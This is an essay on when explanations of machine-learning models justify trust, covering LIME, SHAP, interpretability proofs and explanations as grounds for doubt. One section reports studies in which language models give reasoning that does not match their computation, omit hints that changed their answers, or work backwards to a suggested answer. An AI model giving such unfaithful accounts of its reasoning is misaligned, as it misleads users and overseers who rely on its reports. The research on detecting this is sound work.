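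In the case of the faces, comparing the network with domain knowledge gives the officer a reason to distrust it despite its accuracy. Durán points out that what counts as a crime depends on the law and on disputed social and psychological theories. If a legislature repeals a law, some people who would have counted as criminals no longer do, though their lips are the same as before.

The reply is good, but the missing premise still comes from outside the model. The reply also works only where people already know a lot about the subject. If the skin software responded to a texture that no dermatologist had studied, the dermatologist could not tell from the explanation whether the software had made a discovery or a mistake.

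### A perfect explanation of a perfect model

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations would not solve the problem. In their view, even if a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, the explanation does not describe how the phenomenon works.

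Some scientists train a model on a phenomenon, explain the model, and take the explanation as insight into the phenomenon. They can check whether the explanation describes the model correctly, which they call faithfulness, and whether the model's predictions match what happens, which they call reliability. Neither check involves comparing the inner workings of the model with those of the phenomenon. So however thoroughly scientists do both checks, they still won't know whether the model works as the phenomenon does.

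Oh and Jin support this with three cases. In one, a real study, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back for testing, but attribution maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers showing which side is left, as well as parts of the lungs. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the maps were right about the markers. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, which used different markers. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps had highlighted the markers and the lungs in the same way, and the researchers needed to know about radiology and the sources of the images to see that only the lungs could show disease.

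Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but it would not expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients are positioned might be such a feature. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, a model that responds to positioning will make the same predictions as one that responds to signs of disease, and testing at more hospitals will not distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but testing at more hospitals would not find one. Researchers would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do either, they must already know something about disease or positioning that neither check provides.

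In the last case, the model makes no mistakes. Oh and Jin point out that two models can give the same outputs for every input while working in completely different ways. For example, two programs might predict the tides equally well, one by calculating the pull of the moon and sun on the water and the other by adding up regular waves fitted to past records. Both programs could be explained faithfully, but only the explanation of the first would describe what moves the sea. A scientist who had the first program would believe something true about the sea, but Oh and Jin say she would be right only by luck, because her evidence would have been equally good if she had been given the second.

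This last step would also rule out evidence that Oh and Jin accept. They agree that the dermatologist's evidence that the software is right 95% of the time can justify believing a prediction, but that evidence is equally good whether the output in front of her is right or wrong. They would do better to argue from probability. Finding a perfect predictor of a phenomenon would be strong evidence of how the phenomenon works if nearly all such predictors worked as the phenomenon does, and weak evidence if few did. A scientist cannot learn which is the case from her two checks, so she still needs a premise from elsewhere.

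A scientist could also build the missing premise into the model by allowing only designs that match the known causes of the phenomenon. A faithful explanation of the model would then describe those causes. Oh and Jin reply that the scientist supplied this part of the explanation herself when she chose the design. They do accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, as happened with the knot theorem.

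Their conclusion is about how the world works. They concede that, for prediction, a person may be justified in believing that an output is approximately right without an explanation of why. On their view, the doctor at a hospital like those in the tests needs no explanation to be justified in believing the X-ray model's output.

The track record may be enough for cases like those already tested, but for unfamiliar cases it matters what the model responds to. Suppose the model responds to how patients are positioned, and a new scanner requires every patient to lie in the same way. The outputs will then go wrong, although the model has passed every test so far. Someone who knew the mechanism, and knew that positioning does not cause disease, could have predicted this.

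### Rules whose soundness is known

The argument from transparency succeeds when the missing premise comes from mathematics. To find out whether 7,254 is divisible by 9, a program might add up its digits and check whether the sum, 18, is divisible by 9. Anyone who sees these steps and knows the proof that the rule always works is justified in believing the output without any test results. The justification comes from the proof, not from the simplicity of the rule. A rule that recommends a biopsy if a mole is asymmetric and has grown in the past year is just as easy to follow, but nobody can tell by reading it how often it is right.

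Some very small neural networks are similar to the rule about nines. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that tries to predict the behaviour of neural networks from their internal structure, has published a collection of them. One model described in ARC's *AlgZoo* has 10 parameters and outputs the position of the smaller of two numbers. Nobody programmed a rule into it, so the researchers had to work one out from the trained parameters.

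ARC found that the model in effect multiplies each of two numbers by a positive coefficient and compares the results. The coefficients vary with the inputs, but wherever a difference between them could cause an error, they agree to within about one part in 2,000. The model can therefore be wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured. Estimating the rate that precisely by testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

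In this case, a user can learn more from the mechanism than from an accuracy figure. A test might show that the model is right 99.99% of the time, but the user would not know which outputs were wrong. Someone who knows the mechanism can tell that the output for 3 and 7 is certainly right, and that the output for 5 and 5.0001 needs checking. Her output justification comes from a process explanation and some algebra.

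### Proofs of performance

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the parameters and internal activity of trained networks to find out what algorithms the networks have learned. They usually support their findings with experiments. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to turn such findings into mathematical proofs about how well a model performs.

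"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of all possible lists. They found the largest number using attention, the component of a transformer that determines how much each part of the input influences the output. They gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as they gave a number smaller by one, then copied whatever they were attending to. Given the list 5, 12, 40, 20, a model would attend almost entirely to 40 and output it.

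This description makes it plausible that the models usually find the largest number, but it does not prove it. When a list contains both 40 and 39, the 39 also receives much attention, and other parts of the network have small effects that could change the output. So Gross and colleagues tried to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of particular models. Each proof consisted of a calculation that produced the bound from the model's parameters and a mathematical argument that this calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation.

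The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible lists and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. But it takes a huge number of operations even for this tiny model, and each number added to the list multiplies the count of possible lists by 64.

A shorter proof uses the network's division into three separate paths, two that make up the attention component and one that bypasses it. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model of this design is right about certain simple lists, it must also be right about more complicated ones. To cover the list 5, 12, 40, 20, the proof only has to check lists that keep the largest number and the last one and have at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20. This check takes about four million times fewer operations. The shortest proofs use the whole description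 of the mechanism, including that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

| Proof | Knowledge of the model | Operations | Accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | None | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simple lists | Its three paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shortest proofs | The full mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The figures in the last column fall because the description of the mechanism is only approximately true. Replacing part of a network with a simpler description reduces the number of operations, but researchers then have to assume that whatever the description leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. If it leaves out very little, this assumption lowers the guaranteed accuracy very little. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found that the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher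 for models that fitted the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses such proofs to grade explanations on their accuracy, which raises the guarantee, and their simplicity, which shortens the proof.

Assuming the worst weakens a guarantee much more when errors accumulate. If ten steps each have an error of one unit, the errors could add up to ten, although the total will typically be about three if their directions are random. Gross and colleagues met this problem with the attention pattern, which comes from multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers). They could approximate the product well with one simple pattern, but simplifying each matrix separately would have taken less computation. Each separate simplification had only a small error. However, the researchers had no short way to prove that these errors would not reinforce one another, so they had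 to allow for the worst combination. The error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that networks often have no short, comprehensible reason why their errors stay small. If so, this problem will be worse in larger models, which have many more steps.

These proofs give a process justification, since each is about a model's accuracy over all lists. They are not obviously better evidence than testing. Running a model on 10,000 random lists would almost certainly give its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which is far more informative than a guarantee of 70%. But a proof covers every list, so it does not depend on which ones the researchers picked. This matters most for rare failures, which a random test can easily miss. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under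 Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to want something other than examples. Showing from examples alone that a transformer computes exactly the intended function requires ruling out every other function that its design allows. In some cases, making the design slightly larger than necessary increases the number of examples required from manageable to exponential.

A proof of this kind also requires a formal definition of a right answer. Gross and colleagues could write one down because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact mathematical definition. Nobody can define in terms of pixels which photographs show a melanoma. For the skin software, researchers could at most prove something about the labels in a particular set of photographs, and a pathologist would still have to check whether those labels were right.

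### Larger models

Gross and colleagues left out a standard part of language models, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position in a text separately. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines MLPs in networks trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but treated its MLP as a black box. The paper describes the MLP as approximating an integral, which means adding up many small pieces to estimate an area.

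Progress toward full explanations of larger networks has been slow. In January 2026, the largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Its researchers had also worked extensively on a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 internal units do. Most of those 5 track the largest number so far, leaving out certain positions. Most of the other 11 have too many connections for this kind of analysis. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the network's accuracy from its parameters as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computing. Language models with billions of parameters can easily find the second largest of ten numbers.

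For larger models, researchers have sought weaker guarantees. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of TinyLlama, a small language model, with a more structured substitute and records how far the two differ. A theorem checked in Lean then combines these differences into a limit on the whole model's error. With every block replaced, the model predicted text almost exactly as well as the original on a set of difficult prompts. But *BlockCert* measured the differences on particular inputs, so the limit holds for other inputs only if the blocks do not differ more on them.

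Another approach is to seek good estimates instead of guarantees, which Gross and colleagues had suggested as a way around accumulating errors. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its parameters without running any inputs through it. They approximate the distribution of values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, this was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as random testing, and its advantage was greatest for rare events. However, the main results are for untrained networks with random parameters, and the structure in trained networks could make such estimates harder.

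Other researchers keep the guarantees but restrict them to inputs close to a given one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search vision models for the parts responsible for a behaviour and prove properties of those parts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for attention. If a model attends mainly to three words in one sentence, a researcher can use their method to check whether this remains true for all small changes to the input.

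In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply formal verification to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Researchers often study such models through stand-ins, simpler networks that each imitate one layer and whose parts they can label with words. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer for any input in a small region around a sentence. The limits for existing stand-ins allowed substantial differences, which grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the labels still mean anything there. They reduced the limit by about 90% by retraining a stand-in with verification in mind.

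They cannot yet combine their single-layer results into one result for all of GPT-2. The proof for each layer would have to cover every input that the previous layer might pass on, and the regions their proofs cover are still too small, by a factor of about five in one middle layer. If they succeed, they will establish premise 2 of the argument from transparency for the sentences their proofs cover, because users will know that the explanation matches what the model did. Users will still need another reason to think the model's outputs are true.

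## Whether an explanation describes what the model did

An explanation of how a model works can help someone judge how far to trust it only if the explanation is correct. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* recounts an example from the philosopher Boris Babic. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The clerk's explanation fits the facts of this case, but anyone who believed it would wrongly expect a prisoner in a blue shirt to do better at the next hearing.

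A false process explanation has the same defect. Suppose the dermatologist reads that her software responds to ragged borders, when it actually responds to how dark the photograph is. She will trust its outputs most for moles with very ragged borders, although those outputs are no more reliable than the others.

The most widely used explanation methods produce approximations, so whether an explanation is faithful, meaning true of the model, depends on how people interpret it.

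### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output at a time. It treats the model as a sealed box and builds a much simpler model that imitates it for similar inputs. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes roughly this procedure:

1. Take the input whose output needs explaining, such as a rejected loan application.
2. Make many altered copies of it, with a different income in some and different debts in others. For a photograph, grey out some patches.
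3. Run every copy through the model and record the outputs.
4. Fit a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Report the features with the largest coefficients as the most important ones.

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant the score x² − 4d, where x is the part of the applicant's income above 30,000 euros and d is the applicant's debt, both in thousands of euros. The bank approves anyone who scores zero or more, so the boundary between approval and rejection is a curve. Steve earns 31,000 euros and owes 2,000, so he scores −7. Stacey earns 34,000 and owes 5,000, so she scores −4. The bank rejects them both.

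LIME normally uses many random copies, but four are enough here. Each has an income 1,000 euros higher or lower than the original and debts 1,000 euros higher or lower. All four are equally far from the original, so LIME gives them equal weight.

| | Steve | Stacey |
|---|---|---|
| Score with lower income, lower debts | −4 | −7 |
| Score with higher income, lower debts | 0 | 9 |
| Score with lower income, higher debts | −12 | −15 |
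| Score with higher income, higher debts | −8 | 1 |
| Fitted effect of 1,000 euros more income | +2 | +8 |
| Fitted effect of 1,000 euros more debt | −4 | −4 |

According to these explanations, debts count twice as much as income for Steve but half as much for Stacey. Yet the same model scored both, and their incomes differ by only 3,000 euros. Babic and colleagues, who use the same two names for a pair of loan applicants, point out that this happens because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot stay close to it everywhere. They conclude that LIME only rationalizes individual outputs.

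The example supports a weaker conclusion. Both linear models reproduce their four scores exactly, and an extra 1,000 euros of income would in fact raise Stacey's score by more than Steve's. The explanations become false when someone reads them as the bank's general rule or relies on them for exact figures. Steve's linear model implies that he would need to earn 3,000 euros more to get the loan, but about 1,830 would be enough. Stacey's implies that she would need 375 euros more, but she needs about 470, so the bank would reject her again if she reapplied with exactly 375 more.

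### Shapley values

SHAP, the other leading method, uses an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues explain it with a shared taxi. Alice has a better customer rating than Bob. If she books first, the fare is 10 dollars, and it rises by 10 when Bob joins. If Bob books first, the fare is 15 dollars, and it rises by 5 when Alice joins. The total is 20 dollars either way. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add to the fare in the two orders, which is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars for Alice and (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50 dollars for Bob.

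SHAP explains a model's output by treating the features as passengers and the difference between this person's score and a reference score as the fare. Each feature's share is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the features could join. Twenty features can join in more than two quintillion orders, so in practice SHAP has to estimate the averages.

The bank could compare Steve with an approved customer who earns 33,000 euros, owes 1,000 and scores 5. Steve's score is 12 points lower. His lower income accounts for 8 of those points and his higher debts for 4, whichever feature is added first. So income counts twice as much as debts, the reverse of what LIME found for him. If the bank instead compared him with someone who earns 32,000 euros and owes nothing, his debts would account for 8 points of the 11-point difference.

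These calculations are all correct. LIME estimates how Steve's score would respond to small changes in his application, whereas Shapley values divide up the difference between his score and someone else's. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues observe in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) that explanations of a model's output are almost never unique, and Fleisher reports evidence that LIME and SHAP often disagree in practice. If the bank tells Steve only that his debts were the main reason, he cannot work out what comparison it made, so he doesn't know what the statement means for him.

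### Tests of attribution methods

The bank's formula is short enough to check an explanation against. As Oh acknowledges in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), researchers rarely have a correct explanation of a large network to compare others with. They can still test an explanation for properties that any faithful explanation must have.

One such property is that the explanation must depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this for saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as pictures, like the highlighted pixels in the dermatologist's case. They replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, until the networks could no longer recognize anything. A map of what a trained network had learned should have changed completely. Some methods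 passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, kept producing nearly the same maps, which mostly traced the outlines of objects and resembled the output of software that only detects edges. Such a method would neatly outline a mole whatever the skin software had learned, and the outline might well reassure the dermatologist.

The check rules out some bad methods, but passing it shows only that a map depends on the parameters. The map may still describe them incorrectly.

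Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved more generally that, for models as flexible as neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems cover methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and a reference output, as Shapley values do, and when two models are added together, the scores for the combined model must be the sum of the scores for each.

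A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a score of 5 at an income of 31,000 euros and a score of 9 at the reference income of 40,000. Income is the only feature, so its attribution must be the whole difference, −4. In one model, the score might rise steadily between the two incomes. In another, it might fall until income reaches 33,000 euros and then climb steeply. The attribution is −4 in both, yet earning 1,000 euros more would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

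The simplest remedy is to run the model on the same application with 1,000 euros more income. Approaches designed for a particular question, such as changing the input and watching the output, can be much more reliable than general-purpose ones, according to Oh, who defends attribution methods. The theorems show what a general-purpose score cannot guarantee, but not that it misleads people about most models in use.

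Oh also cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both simple and faithful is computationally intractable. People can also deliberately create misleading explanations.

### Language models that state their reasoning

A language model's stated reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain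 sums from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

The school method is an excellent output justification, because anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is correct. But it is a false process explanation, and it could mislead someone about how the model will handle other sums. A person who carries digits correctly can add numbers of any length, but a model that combines an estimate with a last digit may not be able to.

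The reasoning a model writes before its answer has the same problem. When Claude had to take the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity matching an intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which they found no trace. If a user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led there. The written steps looked plausible in all three cases. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artefacts of the method. In 2025, a person needed several hours to follow the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

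Another approach is to give a model a hint and check whether it mentions the hint in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily a more faithful one.

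Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

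The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

Ordinary users are most likely to supply hints like the first two. A patient might tell the model that his doctor thinks a mole is harmless, then ask for its opinion. If the model agrees, its reasoning may list only medical grounds, and the patient will think he has an independent second opinion.

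The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between them. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. He attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young's two ways of grading the same texts gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, and rates of 68.3% and 98.9% for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The stricter method counted texts whose reasoning depended on the hint, while the other also counted any text that contained certain key phrases.

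A user who sees only a model's final answer may also get a much less faithful explanation than the one in its reasoning text. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. One reason for developers to withhold the full reasoning is that competitors could use it to train their own models.

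### Measurements on newer models

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint and keeps its answer provides no evidence of whether it would have disclosed the hint's influence. Hints also test for only one of the three kinds of unfaithful reasoning that Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In the first, the model settles on an answer and then generates a justification for it, which planted hints can reveal. In the second, the model needs to generate text to reach the answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers can look for this by altering or removing parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes as expected. In the third, the exact choice of words carries information that a reader cannot see, so performance should drop when someone paraphrases the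 reasoning without changing its apparent meaning.

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none had reported a full set of such tests. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, published in September, indicated that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than a previous-generation model's. Anthropic's assessments found unfaithful reasoning in all its recent models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. The two companies measure faithfulness differently, so these results cannot show whose models are more faithful. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. As models become able to do more without writing anything down, readers can infer less from written steps that look complete.

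Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure something else. They hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether he has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

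(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations made the predictor more accurate, with scores from 11% to 37%.

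That could have happened without any self-knowledge, since a sensible explanation from anyone might help the predictor. So Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The other four families showed smaller drops, all statistically significant. A model's explanations therefore contain some information about the model that others lack, but most of the benefit comes from reasons another competent model could have guessed.

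Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle is respectable, so a reader who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt that it had determined the model's choice.

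*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and that existing tests do not suit them. One of its objections is that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a mismatch between explanation and behaviour may be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations scored 35.6%, whereas a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, so randomness explains some of the shortfall but not most of it. An objection that is harder to answer is that asking a model for an explanation can make it perform worse at the task, so a model that explains its answers may not compute them the same way as one that only answers.

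### Explanations as idealized models

LIME's linear models misdescribe the networks they approximate, and most explanations that people can follow are false to some degree. Critics infer that such explanations give people only an illusion of understanding. Fleisher considers the best version of this objection to be that the explaining model computes a different function from the original and does not reproduce its outputs perfectly. An explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding, so, according to the objection, explanations like LIME's don't provide much either.

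Fleisher accepts that the explanations have both faults, but denies that this prevents understanding, because scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they did not interact. Real molecules do interact, and a more complicated equation accounts for this, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours by using a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No real population is like this, but the model shows how sharing can be beneficial in the long run, which would be hard to see if it also included every chance event in breeding and food supply.

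Fleisher thinks LIME simplifies for the same purpose, leaving out most of the network's computation so that a person can see the few features that made a difference to a particular output. According to Fleisher, Páez also starts from what an explanation helps its audience understand.

Zerilli goes further in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, arguing that an explanation that is neither complete nor faithful to the computation can often be enough to judge whether a decision is justified. The explanation must resemble the way people explain actions, in terms of beliefs and aims, and it must track what the system does. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of chess computers, in which a player can predict a program's moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules, without learning anything about its code. The clerk's orange shirt would fail Zerilli's test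 because it does not track the judge's decisions.

This defence shows that a false explanation can be informative. Steve's linear model misdescribed the bank's formula, but it correctly implied that he would get the loan if he earned 1,000 euros more and owed 1,000 less. The comparison with science also suggests using tests to tell useful simplifications from misleading ones. Engineers rely on the gas law because measurements have shown under what conditions it is nearly right. A bank can similarly test a linear explanation on new applications close to Steve's and record how often it matches the model's output. Fleisher says that explanations should meet the same standards as scientific models, and he admits that many current ones may not. Oh similarly wants scientists to treat explanations as sources of hypotheses, which they then test.

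Even a well-tested explanation of this kind does not by itself justify trusting a model's outputs. LIME's best-known success was showing that a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this understands the model better but trusts it less. The idealization defence shows that an approximate explanation can be true enough of a model's behaviour, but the dermatologist would still need to know whether the features the explanation identifies indicate cancer.

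The analogy with physics is weakest for rare influences. A physicist can ignore the forces between molecules because measurements show that they hardly matter at ordinary pressures, but a person deciding whether to trust a model may care most about a factor that rarely affects its output. Suppose the bank's model also subtracts 50 points from anyone over sixty who owes more than 10,000 euros. Steve is thirty-five and owes 2,000, and none of the altered copies of his application meets both conditions, so LIME's explanation for him stays the same and is as accurate as before. Someone would have to run the model on older applicants with large debts to find the penalty.

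## Explanations as grounds for doubt

Some of the explanations described so far made people trust a model less. The highlighted pixels gave the dermatologist a reason to reject an output, and LIME discredited a wolf detector by showing that it relied on snow. Explanations may be better at removing trust than at creating it. A person who finds one serious flaw can lose her justification for trusting a model, but reading many explanations without noticing a flaw may not tell her whether there is one.

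Philosophers call information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief a defeater. An explanation of a machine-learning model can provide a defeater by revealing a flaw in how the model works. The flaw is often reliance on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it.

### Two kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a belief false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. If a wall looks red and its painter says it is white, he rebuts the belief that it is red. If he says instead that a red lamp is shining on it, he undercuts that belief. The wall may still be red, but a white wall would look the same under that lamp.

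Suppose 10% of the moles photographed at the dermatologist's clinic are cancer, and that in tests the software flagged 90% of cancers and 5% of harmless moles. Among 1,000 moles at the clinic, it would flag 90 cancers and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged mole would have a 67% chance of being cancer. An engineer then discovers that the software responds only to the type of camera. Most of the cancer photographs in the tests came from a cancer hospital that used a different camera from everyone else. At the clinic, the camera has nothing to do with disease, so the discovery undercuts the output and the chance of cancer goes back to 10%. A pathologist's report that the tissue is harmless would instead rebut the output and bring the chance close to zero.

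Explanations of how a model reached its output mostly provide undercutting defeaters, which weaken the grounds for believing the output without showing that it is false. If an explanation gives a doctor reason to doubt a model's classification of a mole as malignant, she should look for other evidence. If she mistook the explanation for evidence that the mole is benign, she would send the patient home.

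### Snow, asthma and X-ray markers

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad wolf detector on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight outputs were correct, but the model misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same ten photographs, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

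The study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The model's two mistakes were also a strong hint, since nearly half the students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. The study did not include a sound model, so it cannot show whether explanations would have made the students distrust that too.

Another of their experiments compared two models that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One relied heavily on authors' names and other features peculiar to its training data, a collection of old newsgroup posts. It classified 94.0% of further posts from this collection correctly, compared with 88.6% for a version trained on cleaned data. On newly collected web pages, the first model was right 57.3% of the time and the cleaned one 69.0%. People without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two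 models and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages, although they never saw its results there. If they had chosen by accuracy on the old posts, they would have picked the other model.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one set of patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But a separate system that learned readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.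 A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have put them in danger.

Nobody had explained how the neural networks worked, but the researchers inferred that they must also have learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct this pattern, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received special care and so looked safe to send home. The simpler model they chose had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix it by changing a single number.

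In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a model that adds up a separate graph for each factor, plus a few for pairs of factors. It was slightly more accurate than the other models they tried, and anyone could read the graphs. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. One flaw can therefore be evidence of others with the same cause, and fixing it does not by itself restore the trust people had before.

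Whether the asthma pattern is a defeater depends on what the output is for. According to the slides of a talk by Caruana (2022), *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and asthmatics do die less often under that care. A doctor deciding whom to admit wants to know what would happen to the patient at home. The fact that asthmatics received intensive care undercuts her inference from a low score to a low risk at home, and her knowledge that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous rebuts the conclusion. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same special care.

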